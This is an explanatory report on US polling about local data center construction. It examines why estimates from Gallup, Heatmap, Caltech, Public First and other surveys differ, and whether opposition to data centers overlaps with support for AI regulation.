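# Polling on local data centers and its overlap with support for AI regulation

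## What data center polls ask and why their results differ

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software. Banks, hospitals and video services have depended on them for decades. AI has increased their number because developers need thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months to train a model, and then more chips to respond to its users. The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale". Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) estimate in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that a 100-megawatt site, which is modest by current standards, uses as much electricity as 90,000 homes.

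*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 50 US counties had banned data centers, nearly all temporarily, and developers had cancelled at least 88 projects since 2021. Pollsters now regularly measure local opposition, meaning the share of respondents who say they oppose building a data center in their area, community or neighborhood. The results matter to campaigners for stricter AI rules because a majority that opposes data centers might also support regulating AI.

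Poll estimates of local opposition to data centers vary widely. In June 2026, the advisory firm Milltown Partners reported 34%, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), while the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reported 65%.

### Net support, margins and samples

Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, counting strong and mild answers together on each side. In Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, 43% of voters supported building data centers in the United States and 34% opposed it, for net support of +9. When the question was about "your community", 35% supported it and 44% opposed it, for net support of −9, which is 18 points lower. Climate Power wants data centers to run on wind and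 solar power, but it has no obvious stake in that difference. Net support doesn't show how many people are undecided, so it is +8 both in a country split 50 to 42 and in one split 20 to 12.

The margin of error measures how far a result would wander by chance if the pollster ran the same survey again and again. By convention, 95 in 100 of those results should fall within it. For a June 2026 poll of 2,023 adults by the company YouGov, CBS News (2026) published the formula:

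$$\pm 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + CV^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents, and $CV$ measures how unequal their weights are. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race and education, but this makes the estimates less precise. With equal weights, 2,023 people would give a margin of error of ±2.2 points. The CBS weights had a $CV$ of 0.8, which raises the margin to ±2.8 points.

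The formula accounts only for chance, not for bias in who joins a panel or who answers, or for the effect of the question. Most of these surveys use online panels, which are standing pools of people who have agreed to answer questions. Members of YouGov's opt-in panel sign themselves up, and the company then selects and weights them to resemble the country. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 8,512 adults about data centers in January, recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so people cannot volunteer.

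Pollsters also differ in whom they count. Some survey all adults, while others survey only registered voters, who are older on average, or the still narrower group of likely voters, whom the pollster expects to turn out. An older sample can make data centers look more or less popular, because the age gap has differed between polls. In a November 2025 poll by Ipsos for the property firm Redfin, 50% of millennials but only 22% of baby boomers said they would support an AI data center in their neighborhood, according to Redfin's *Nearly Half of Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Neighborhoods*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that by the summer of 2026 opposition was highest among younger adults.

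### Place, answer options and the mention of AI

Results vary most consistently with where the question places the data center. The Climate Power poll shows this, as does Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), which found that in April 2026, 53% of registered voters opposed construction nationally, 65% opposed it locally, and 73–74% opposed it on property near their homes. Headlines about the same poll could therefore report opposition figures about 20 points apart.

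Mentioning AI, on its own, has only a small effect on the results. In a survey experiment, Change Research told some respondents that data centers power technologies such as AI and told others that they store information and process data. Nationally, opposition was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it. For local construction, there was almost no difference.

Gaps between pollsters are much larger than that. In May 2026, RMG Research described data centers by their everyday internet uses and did not mention AI, as shown in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026). Napolitan News Service's *25% Want Feds Deciding Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) reports that 49% favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed one. The University of Virginia's question a month later mentioned AI, and opposition was 25 points higher. Change Research's experiment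 suggests that the term "AI" itself explains little of this gap. The rest of the description probably matters more, because voters who have just read about familiar online services picture a different building than those who have just read about machine intelligence. The polls also used different samples.

In *Questions* (2026), Rasmussen Reports told likely voters that computer companies were putting up "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI, and then asked about a proposal in their community. The word "massive" may put people off and "needed" may reassure them, and the result doesn't show which had more effect.

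Polls also differ in the answers they offer. Some include a neutral midpoint, some offer "not sure" or "no opinion", and some press people to choose a side. A midpoint suits people who have thought about the matter and find the costs and benefits about even, while "not sure" suits those who have never thought about it. People with a weak lean may choose either, which would lower the shares counted as supporting or opposing. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that when the firm Public First asked 2,093 adults in January 2026 about a data center within three miles of home, 36% neither supported nor opposed it and only 28% opposed it.

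### Two YouGov surveys a month apart

In November 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for researchers at Harvard and MIT. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 32% opposed a data center in their area and about 40% supported one. Between December 1 and 9, YouGov surveyed 2,247 registered voters for Clark and Halsey, and more than 60% were opposed. The polls had margins of error of ±3 and ±2.3 points, so chance could explain a difference of roughly 4 points between them, but opposition differed by 28 points or more.

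The two questionnaires had little in common beyond their subject. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), respondents to the Harvard–MIT survey rated their support for four projects "in your area": a car factory, a big warehouse for online orders, a petrochemical plant and a data center. The scale ran from strong support to strong opposition, with a neutral midpoint. Respondents also judged how a data center would affect jobs, growth, prices and pollution.

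Caltech's respondents first read a passage about a hyperscale data center for training AI. They read that a Microsoft site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 to train an AI model, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. Respondents then answered the question about "a hyperscale data center in your local area", with "not sure" as an option.

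The comparisons with swimming pools and smelters made little difference. All three groups read a passage with the water and electricity figures before answering, so the experiment did not measure how many people the passage itself turned against the project.

Other surveys from the same winter help to narrow things down.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Place in the question | Support | Oppose | Neither side |
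|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard–MIT, from Axios | November 2025 | your area | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Ipsos for Redfin | November 2025 | your neighborhood | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Change Research | December 5–10, 2025 | your local area | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| Caltech, from Clark and Halsey | December 1–9, 2025 | your local area | under 15% | over 60% | over 25% |
| Public First, from Plautz and Marshall | January 16–19, 2026 | within three miles of home | 37% | 28% | 36% |

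Excluding Caltech, support ranges only from 36% to 40% across the other four surveys, while opposition ranges from 28% to 52% and is lower where the figure in the last column is higher. This is roughly what we would expect if a comfortable middle answer attracted mild opponents more than mild supporters. Four surveys are not many, and they differ in other ways, but they suggest that the midpoint option explains a good deal of Harvard–MIT's low opposition.

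It does not explain Caltech's result. More than a quarter of Caltech's respondents also took no side, about as many as in the Harvard–MIT survey, yet opposition was the highest in the table. Support was unusually low, most likely because of the passage about water and electricity and perhaps also the word "hyperscale". Caltech's next survey supports this explanation. In March 2026, Clark and colleagues asked 2,187 people about a proposed data center in their county, this time after a series of questions on bans, and 32% supported it. Nothing in the other polls suggests that Americans had become more favorable to data centers over the winter.

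Differences in timing and in who was surveyed (registered voters or all adults) explain little of the gap between polls. Change Research's figure for local opposition doubled from 26% to 52% between March and December 2025, but that is only about three points a month. About two thirds of American adults are registered to vote, so if 60% of registered voters were opposed, opposition among all adults would be 40% even if no unregistered adult were opposed.

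The passage, the type of data center, the answer options, the other three projects and the sample all changed at once. No experiment varied them one at a time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 28-point difference.

### Trends within one series

Repeating a question avoids much of this problem, because the wording affects the results in the same way each time. Rasmussen Reports has asked its question twice. Its *Data Centers* reported that 52% of 1,129 likely voters opposed a data center in their community and 39% supported one. Rasmussen calls this its July figure, after the publication date, but the interviews took place on June 21–23. On November 15–17, after the midterm elections, opposition was 57% and support 35% among 1,045 likely voters, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Strong opposition rose from 35% to 38%.

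Each Rasmussen result has a margin of error of ±3 points. The margin on the difference between the two is larger, about 4.2 points, because chance can push them in opposite directions. The five-point rise is slightly larger than that margin, but the four-point drop in support is within it, so the Rasmussen figures alone would be weak evidence of a trend.

Ipsos repeated Redfin's question in May 2026 and found that opposition had risen from 47% to 53% in six months, according to Inman's *More Americans oppose AI data centers than a year ago* (2026). Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compared Pew's January results with those from a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby had risen from 30% to 49%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment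 had risen from 39% to 54%. The series differ on the level of opposition but all show it rising, and this trend is safer to rely on than the level.

### How firm the answers are

Many poll respondents know little about data centers. In the CBS News poll of June 2–4, 2026, more than twice as many adults opposed a new data center in their area as favored one, and many were unsure. Few said they knew a lot about data centers, according to the headline of CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). In January, only a quarter of respondents to Pew Research Center's *Wave 185* (2026) had heard a lot about data centers, and half had heard a little. When Public First included wrong descriptions of a data center among the answer choices, 15% of people picked one, such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games.

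In the CBS poll, the less people felt they knew about data centers, the less likely they were to favor a local one. Miller (2026), in *CBS poll*, quotes the pollsters as adding that people tended not to favor one however much they felt they knew. The pattern may encourage supporters of data centers, but it doesn't show that information wins people over. People who work in technology, or who live near an older data center without trouble, may both know more and object less. Change Research also reports that awareness grew over 2025, when opposition rose sharply.

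Respondents' limited knowledge of data centers shows in their inconsistent answers. In Caltech's March survey, Clark and colleagues first asked about a national ban on data centers, which 35% supported and 20% opposed, with 45% not sure. They then asked those who had not supported a national ban about a state ban, which brought the share supporting either to 46%. They asked those who had supported neither about a county ban, which brought the total to 52%. Everyone then answered the question about a data center in their own county. About 10% of the sample supported both a ban and the data center in their county.

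The researchers concluded that these people did not grasp that a ban would stop the local project. That may be right for most of them, though a few could have wanted a ban in general but also wanted the tax revenue if data centers came anyway. The group makes up about a fifth of those who backed a ban and nearly a third of those who supported the local data center. If one respondent in ten gives conflicting answers to two questions about data centers, some of the apparent overlap (or lack of it) between views on data centers and views on AI will also be noise.

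### Three meanings of "predicts"

Someone who claims that opposition to data centers predicts support for AI regulation could mean any of three things.

One possibility is that opposition to local data centers and demand for AI regulation rise together over time. Testing this takes repeated surveys with both questions worded the same way each time, which Annenberg conducted in spring and summer 2026. Local opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, while the share saying that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%, so the two did not move together over those four months. Even if they had, a common cause such as heavy news coverage of AI could have driven both.

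Another is that the same people hold both views, an individual-level association. Two separate percentages cannot establish this, even if both are majorities. In Annenberg's figures, 61% oppose a local data center and 68% want more regulation, so the groups must overlap by at least 29% of the public (61 + 68 − 100) and could overlap by as much as 61%. The share of opponents who want more AI regulation could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be 68%, the same as for everyone. Showing a link requires a cross-tabulation, a table of how people who gave each answer to the data center question answered the AI question, in which opponents want regulation more often than everybody else does.

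Such a table can still mislead readers about why two opinions go together. Democrats, for instance, might dislike data centers and like regulation for unrelated reasons. The Harvard–MIT survey shows how much an association can shrink when other opinions are taken into account. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. When Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard professor who designed the survey, accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the estimated link fell by about half. The reason for an association may not matter to a campaign looking for signatures, which only needs to know where its sympathizers are, but it matters a great deal to anyone explaining public opinion.

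The most demanding meaning of overlap is causal, where changing a person's view of data centers changes their view of AI regulation. People who predict that zoning fights will build a movement to restrain AI are assuming this kind of link. A survey experiment could test it by having a randomly chosen half of respondents read something that turns them against a local data center, then asking everyone about AI rules. The passage would have to change opinions of data centers without mentioning AI, which could affect both opinions directly. Caltech's comparisons with swimming pools and smelters barely changed opinions of data centers, so they could not have revealed any resulting effect on opinions of AI. Views of AI may also influence views of data centers. Clark and Halsey found moderate and heavy users of AI chatbots 20% more supportive of local data centers, which could mean that people who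 like AI products tolerate the facilities that run them.

"AI regulation" here means rules on developing or using AI itself. Rasmussen also asked in its June survey whether Congress should regulate data center construction or leave it to state and local governments, but that question is about who decides on buildings. A voter can want Congress to stay out of construction and still want a federal law on AI. A moratorium, a temporary halt to approving or building data centers, is harder to classify, because a national one would slow AI down whether or not its supporters cared about AI. Many supporters may be thinking of electricity. In Caltech's March poll, more than 45% of respondents named electricity use as their main environmental concern about data centers.

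A general question about AI regulation, like Annenberg's, lets respondents decide for themselves what regulation covers. One person who thinks the government has done too little may have fake videos in mind, while another is thinking of hiring software or children's chatbots. Measures aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, are much more specific, such as mandatory testing before release or a deliberate slowdown in building stronger systems. Someone may want the law to protect children from chatbots but have no view on whether a company should train a larger model next year. To find out whether people who oppose data centers also support frontier AI measures, a pollster has to name those measures in the question.

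## Gallup and Heatmap Pro: data centers compared with power plants

In March, Gallup (2026) asked Americans about data centers for the first time, in a question that didn't mention AI regulation. It also asked the same people almost the same question about a nuclear power plant, so readers can compare opposition to data centers with opposition to nuclear plants, which many people have feared for decades.

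Interviewers phoned a random sample of 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18, and the margin of error was ±4 points. They asked whether people would "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" each of two projects. One was "the construction of a data center in your area", meant "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." The other was a nuclear energy plant, "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." The order of the two questions varied between interviews.

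| Answer | Data center for AI | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7% | 18% |
| Somewhat favor | 20% | 27% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% | 19% |
| Strongly oppose | 48% | 34% |
| No opinion | 3% | 2% |
| Total opposed | 71% | 53% |
| Net support | −44 | −8 |

Opposition to the data center was 18 points higher than opposition to the power plant (71% versus 53%), a gap much too large to be due to chance. Fortune (2026) reported that people would rather live near a power plant than a data center, which slightly overstates the result. Respondents did not have to choose between the two. At least 24% opposed both (71 + 53 − 100), and they might have picked either one if pressed.

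The gap also varies widely between groups. Among men, 68% opposed the data center and 38% opposed the nuclear plant, a gap of 30 points. Among women, the figures were 76% and 67%, a gap of 9. Men were slightly less likely than women to oppose the data center, but their gap is wider because they were much less likely to oppose the nuclear plant. Adults under 35 had a gap of 27 points, and those aged 55 and over had a gap of 10. The margins of error for groups of this size are ±6 points or more, which is not enough to explain differences this large.

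Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* gives 63% as the highest opposition to a local nuclear plant since the question began in 2001. Opposition to a local data center is eight points higher. Gallup recorded the 63% figure in 2001 and 2005, but it has asked about nuclear plants only six times, in 2001, each year from 2004 to 2007, and 2026, all fairly calm years. It has no readings from the months after the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) or Fukushima (2011), when opposition may well have been higher.

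Nuclear plants were less popular than solar, wind or gas plants when America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked about new plants in the respondent's area. *Most Support Building More Power Plants, But the Type of Plant Matters* reports 80% support for solar, 74% for wind, 64% for natural gas and 46% for nuclear, while respondents opposed coal plants. The nuclear figure is close to Gallup's 45%. If the two surveys are comparable, data centers rank far below solar, wind and gas plants, but this is a loose inference because the samples and wording differ. Whether data centers rank above or below coal plants remains open.

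The placement of Gallup's question may also have affected the result. Gallup asked it in its annual environment survey, after respondents had rated how much they worried about a list of environmental problems. The list included the environmental impact of AI data centers, which worried 46% a great deal and 24% a fair amount. Hearing data centers described as an environmental problem first could have raised opposition to building them by a few points, but Gallup did not test this by leaving the item out for some respondents.

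### Why a low rank doesn't reveal a cause

Someone's view of a local project depends at least on how much they value its purpose and how much harm they expect from living near it, whether through noise, danger, water use or higher bills. They will support the project if the value outweighs the harm. A data center can rank below a nuclear plant because people value AI less than electricity, because they expect more harm from the building, or both. The ranking reflects only the difference between value and harm, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

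Gallup's results don't distinguish between different reasons for accepting a nuclear plant but refusing a data center. Gallup counts someone who uses a chatbot every day but worries that the local wells will run dry the same way as someone who has no worries about water but expects AI to take her job, although the second person is much more likely to support rules on AI. The 71% who oppose a data center could all be like the first person or all be like the second.

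Gallup's wording also complicates the comparison because it says what each project is for. Nearly everybody uses electricity, while many people have no use for AI, so the projects differ in their apparent benefits as well as in their physical facilities.

A data center's ranking can also change when opinions of the project it is compared with change. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose seven points between 2021 and 2026, to a record 46%. Opposition to a local nuclear plant is ten points below its 2001 level. Some of the 18-point gap therefore comes from nuclear power becoming more popular. Support for more wind power, however, has fallen 11 points since 2021. Pew Research Center found in March 2026 that 71% of Republicans put oil, coal and gas ahead of wind and solar,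 double the share six years earlier. Republican voters could come to prefer a data center to a wind farm even if their opinion of data centers did not improve.

### The reasons opponents gave

In an April web survey, Gallup asked members of its standing panel why they would favor or oppose a local data center. They answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. The table combines Gallup's published figures with figures from Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* and the news site Zeale.

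| Reason for opposing | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic, health and property values | 22% |
| Economic effects, such as higher utility bills | about 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Negative view of AI in general | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, ethics and privacy | 13% |
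| Jobs, or AI replacing people | 12% |

Zeale concluded that opposition seemed to stem from concerns about the environment and quality of life rather than from objections to AI itself. That fairly describes the most common answers, but the share of opponents who named AI is unclear. The percentages add up to well over 100, so many people gave more than one reason. The share who gave at least one of the three AI answers could be anywhere from 14%, if the same people gave all three, to 39%, if no one gave more than one. Finding the exact share would require a combined total for the three categories that counts each person once.

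Even the exact share would be a poor guide to how many opponents are uneasy about AI, because people asked about local construction tend to give local reasons. Of those who favored a data center in their area, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue. According to Engadget, only 9% said that they already used AI, 6% that AI was the future or inevitable, and 1% that they already supported AI or technology in general. Many more supporters than that must use AI or think well of it, but they didn't give it as a reason for wanting a data center nearby. Opponents who distrust AI may likewise have left it out.

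Emmet Penney, a historian of nuclear power at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, sees a similar pattern in the movements against nuclear plants and data centers. He told Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, that the first focused on radioactive waste and the second focuses on water use, and that both environmental harms are minor compared with the benefits. He thinks the deeper worry is losing control over everyday life, "because artificial intelligence means change". If he is right, the answers in Gallup's follow-up understate the role of AI. But Penney offered no survey evidence, and people who say they are worried about water may be stating their real concern.

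The March survey gives the environmental explanation some independent support. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and cost of energy (73% compared with 65%). People who worry about the environment also differ politically from those who don't, which could account for part of the 26-point gap. Environmental worry can't be the whole explanation, because a slight majority of adults who don't worry about the environment were also opposed.

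### From an even split to three quarters opposed

Gallup has polled on data centers only once. Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro, has asked the same question four times, most recently through the polling firm Embold Research, which texts registered voters a link to an online questionnaire. In the version Heatmap published in February 2026, respondents first read that data centers hold the servers behind the internet, apps and AI, and were then asked, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" The description is fairly mild and lists AI last.

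| Fieldwork | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43% | 42% | 15% | +1 |
| February 2026 | 28% | 52% | 20% | −24 |
| May 15–28, 2026 | 21% | 71% | 8% | −50 |
| August 8–13, 2026 | 12–17% | 75% | 8–13% | −63 to −58 |

The three 2026 surveys had 2,091 respondents in February, 4,118 in May and 2,045 in August. The margin of error was ±1.6 points in May and ±2.3 in August, and February's would have been close to August's.

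Heatmap's February article put support in the first survey at 44%, for net support of +2, while Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* and other later accounts put it at 43%. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) put opposition in February at 51%, down from the 52% originally published. Rounding is the most likely reason for these differences, since a total can shift by a point if the pollster rounds the strong and mild answers before adding them. The table uses 43% for August 2025 and the original figures for February.

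The ranges in the last row are calculated from net support by type of area. Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) gives net support in August 2026 as −60 in urban areas, −58 in suburbs and −63 in rural areas. The national figure is an average of the three, so it must lie between −63 and −58. Since 75% were opposed, support was between 12% and 17%.

Net support fell by 51 points between August 2025 and May 2026, and by roughly 60 over the full year. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, described the change over the year as 33 points, which is the rise in opposition alone. Net support falls faster because a voter who switches from support to opposition both lowers support and raises opposition.

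Common Dreams quoted Justin Slaughter, of the investment firm Paradigm, as writing that opponents were "converting supporters not just to neutral but to opposition". Each survey questioned different people, so none could track whether individual supporters changed sides, but the totals support his claim. If every voter who was unsure in August 2025 had turned against data centers and no supporter had, opposition would have reached only 57%. For it to reach 75%, another 18% of voters, or about two in five supporters, had to switch to opposition. This assumes that the samples represent the same electorate and that few people moved in the other direction.

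Support for data centers had probably been falling for months before Heatmap's first poll found an even split in August 2025. Change Research (2026), which asked about construction across the United States, found 65% of voters in support and 14% opposed in March 2025, 45% and 42% in December, and about 36% and 53% in April 2026. Net support fell from +51 to +3 and then to −17.

Opposition rose faster in Heatmap's series than in most of the others. It rose 19 points between the February and May surveys, while Ipsos recorded only a six-point rise between November and May on the question it first asked for Redfin. Politico's *Poll* (2026) shows that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose 22 points between January and October, from 28% to 50%. The level of opposition Heatmap found is also at the high end. A Decision Desk poll that TechRadar (2026) reported alongside Heatmap's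 August survey found 69% opposed, and Rasmussen Reports found 57% in November.

Different answer options explain some of this, but Embold's recruitment method may too. Its text message invitations are easy to ignore, and people with strong feelings may be more likely to tap the link. If opponents became more likely to respond as the subject became more contentious, the series would overstate how fast opinion changed. Weighting by age, race or education wouldn't correct for that.

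Local votes suggest that the high opposition in polls is plausible. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. These places don't represent the whole country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project or an organized campaign already exists. Still, the result shows that people who tell pollsters they oppose a data center will also vote that way.

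Gallup found 71% opposition in March, compared with 52% in Heatmap's survey a month earlier. Much of the gap comes from undecided respondents, who made up a fifth of Heatmap's sample and 3% of Gallup's. Among people who took a side, opposition was 65% in Heatmap's survey and 72% in Gallup's. A month of falling support, Gallup's emphasis on AI and its earlier questions about the environment could easily account for the remaining seven points.

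### The comparison with fracking

In August, just after finding 75% opposition to local data centers, Heatmap argued that fracking was never this unpopular. Fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock, spread quickly across the United States in the 2010s. Opposition peaked in the spring of 2020, when 60% of Americans told Pew that they opposed expanding it. Heatmap therefore rejected commentators' suggestion that data centers will follow the same course as fracking, with Democratic states banning them and Republican states collecting the tax revenue.

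Pew asked about expanding fracking in general, while Heatmap asked about a data center near the respondent's home. Data centers are considerably less popular when polls ask about a local site instead of the whole country, as the Climate Power and Change Research polls showed. The fairer comparison is with national opposition to data centers, which Change Research put at 53% in April, or about 60% of those who took a side. Opposition kept rising after April, so by August data centers may have been somewhat more unpopular nationally than fracking ever was. But the 15-point gap that Heatmap points to comes largely from the difference between the questions. A poll about a fracking well near the respondent's home would probably also have found more than 60% opposed.

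Heatmap's other argument, a comparison with fracking, is stronger. In every poll it could find, a majority of Republicans supported expanding fracking, whereas its August survey found their net support for a local data center was −43. Even after a generous adjustment for the local wording, Republicans would still be far less supportive of data centers than they were of fracking. This weakens the forecast that states will divide along party lines.

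Heatmap notes that fracking began to regain popularity after Joe Biden became president, and calls this a case of "thermostatic" opinion, the public's tendency to move against whatever the current government is promoting. Donald Trump has promoted data centers heavily, so some of the opposition to them could be a reaction to his administration and might fade under a less enthusiastic president.

### Power bills, cash payments and pessimism about AI

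Heatmap mainly attributes the fall in support to electricity prices. For Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*, Embold gave voters about a dozen possible causes of rising prices and asked whether they blamed each "a lot," "a little," or "not at all." In August 2025, 28% blamed new data centers a lot, which put them near the bottom of the list. In May 2026, 53% did, and data centers had moved to the top (Meyer 2026, *The Backlash to the Boom*).

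Blame and opposition rose together, by 25 and 29 points. Higher bills may have turned people against data centers, or people who had come to dislike data centers for other reasons may have become more willing to blame them for their bills.

The regional results slightly support the second explanation. According to Heatmap, data centers have so far raised prices in only a few areas, most notably the PJM electricity market, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Yet voters' answers were fairly consistent across the country. Even in the West, where wildfire costs are pushing rates up, data centers came within a point of the top of the list. If voters had been judging by their own bills, their answers would have varied more by region, so many were probably going by the news.

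Bills can't account for all of the opposition. Since 71% of voters opposed a local data center and 53% blamed data centers a lot for prices, at least 18% of voters, or a quarter of opponents, opposed one without assigning data centers that much blame.

Lundry nevertheless thinks the November votes were about affordability, not AI. Sarah Hunt, who runs the right-leaning Rainey Center, similarly told Heatmap that the public objects to paying for data centers through power bills, not to the data centers themselves. The center's polling found that voters became more supportive of AI data centers when they heard about policies such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of connecting their sites to the grid. Electricity costs therefore seem to sway some people, though the remaining opponents may have other objections.

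Shortly before the midterm elections, Trump urged companies to pay communities or their residents a "dividend" for accepting data centers. Heatmap Pro asked about the idea in a later survey of 2,500 registered voters, conducted in early to mid-October. Respondents could name the one-time cash payment they would accept for a data center near them, up to $999,999, or say that no amount would be enough. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority refused any payment. Among those who would take the money, the median was around $10,000. The mean was much higher, at $146,000, because a number of people entered the maximum.

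The average Texas electricity bill was $252 in July, so $10,000 would cover such a bill for more than three years. If higher bills were the only objection, most people should have been able to name a price, so the result suggests that they had other objections too. It doesn't show whether those concern water, noise, the landscape or AI. Respondents also gave up nothing by refusing hypothetical money, and some may have been rejecting the idea of a payoff. When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, they compared it to a bribe.

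Heatmap's May survey dealt more directly with AI. Meyer reports that 45% of voters were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and 55% about its effect on society. A majority supported a nationwide moratorium on data centers in some form, and 40% strongly supported a temporary pause. Caltech's March poll had found much less support for a national ban, but a pause is a milder measure, and opinion had also hardened between the two polls.

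The same people may not hold all of these views. Since 71% of voters oppose a local data center and 55% expect AI to harm society, between 26% (71 + 55 − 100) and 55% hold both views. At least 16% oppose the data center but don't expect AI to harm society, so pessimism about AI, like bills, can't explain everyone's opposition.

One hint of a connection appears in the results by age. According to Meyer, adults under 34 stood out for their opposition to both data centers and AI, and men over 65 were the only group optimistic about AI's effect on their lives. Heatmap also found that voters aged 18–34 were the most likely to blame data centers for power prices, at 67%, compared with 44% of those over 65. Young adults might therefore dislike data centers because of AI, their power bills, or some other difference from older people. Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age,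 which makes the pattern less certain.

Heatmap asked about local data centers, AI and a moratorium in the same survey, so a cross-tabulation could show how many voters held all three views. It wouldn't measure support for AI regulation, because someone can be pessimistic about AI's effect on society and also doubt that the government could do anything useful about it.

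## Public First and ITIF: data centers for banking and data centers for AI

The firm Public First surveyed 2,007 US adults online between August 8 and 12, 2026, in partnership with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit that wants the country to build more data centers. Public First asked about data centers for different uses, which is one way to find out whether people object to the building or to AI. More people supported than opposed building data centers for banking, video and photo storage, but respondents split about evenly on data centers for training AI models.

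ITIF openly supports building data centers. In *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, compares data centers to the highways that made cars useful and warns that blocking them would leave the country with less investment. The panel at the launch webinar, ITIF's *Can the United States Win the AI Race* (2026), included speakers from two technology trade groups. An advocate of data centers gains little by exaggerating their unpopularity, except perhaps to alarm its allies. ITIF's interest is therefore a better reason to question its interpretation of the percentages than to question the percentages themselves.

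### Ten local projects

Respondents said whether they would support or oppose each of ten projects in their community.

| Project | Net support | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing | +43 | 58% | 15% |
| Road or highway | +30 | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farm | +25 | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | +21 | 44% | 23% |
| Wind farm | +21 | 43% | 22% |
| Train station | +18 | 43% | 25% |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 42% | 26% |
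| Office complex | +10 | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | +2 | 35% | 33% |
| New data center | −20 | 26% | 46% |

Data centers ranked below power plants here, as they did in Gallup's comparison with a nuclear plant. Their net support was 41 points below that of a warehouse, probably the most similar building on the list. Both are large and plain, but a warehouse needs far less electricity and water. People evidently dislike something about a data center besides its size, though the ranking doesn't show what.

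Public First also asked about nearby land with no other viable use. Overall, 49% preferred to leave it undeveloped and 33% preferred a data center. Among people planning to vote in the midterms, 56% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters would leave it undeveloped. The overall 49% is close to the 46% who opposed a data center in their community, so few opponents seem to object only because they would rather have housing or shops on the site. But some people prefer empty land to any building, so Public First would have needed to ask the same question about a warehouse to learn how much of the 49% is about data centers.

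Data centers were not yet last in January, when Public First ran a similar list for Politico. Plautz and Marshall report that 37% supported a data center within three miles of home, compared with 36% for a power plant, 45% for a train station, 49% for a shopping mall, 50% for a delivery warehouse and 53% for a highway. By August, support had fallen by 11 points for a data center and by one to seven points for the other five projects. The wording differed a little between the two lists, which may explain some of the smaller drops.

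The two Ipsos surveys for Redfin show the same pattern with identical answer options. Each survey asked 4,000 adults about building an AI data center in their neighborhood. Redfin published the second set of results in July in *Most Americans Say “Not in My Backyard” to AI Data Centers* (2026).

| Building type | Opposed, November 2025 | Opposed, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 47% | 53% |
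| Converting single-family homes into smaller dwellings | 46% | 48% |
| New apartment complex | 37% | 39% |
| Mixed-use development | 31% | 32% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, so the margin on a change is about ±2.7, and only the rise in opposition to data centers exceeds that. In November, Americans were about as opposed to a data center as to splitting up houses on their street. Six months later, they were clearly more opposed to the data center. Redfin published figures only for data centers and types of housing, so its ranking doesn't compare data centers with other industrial sites.

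### Changing the purpose

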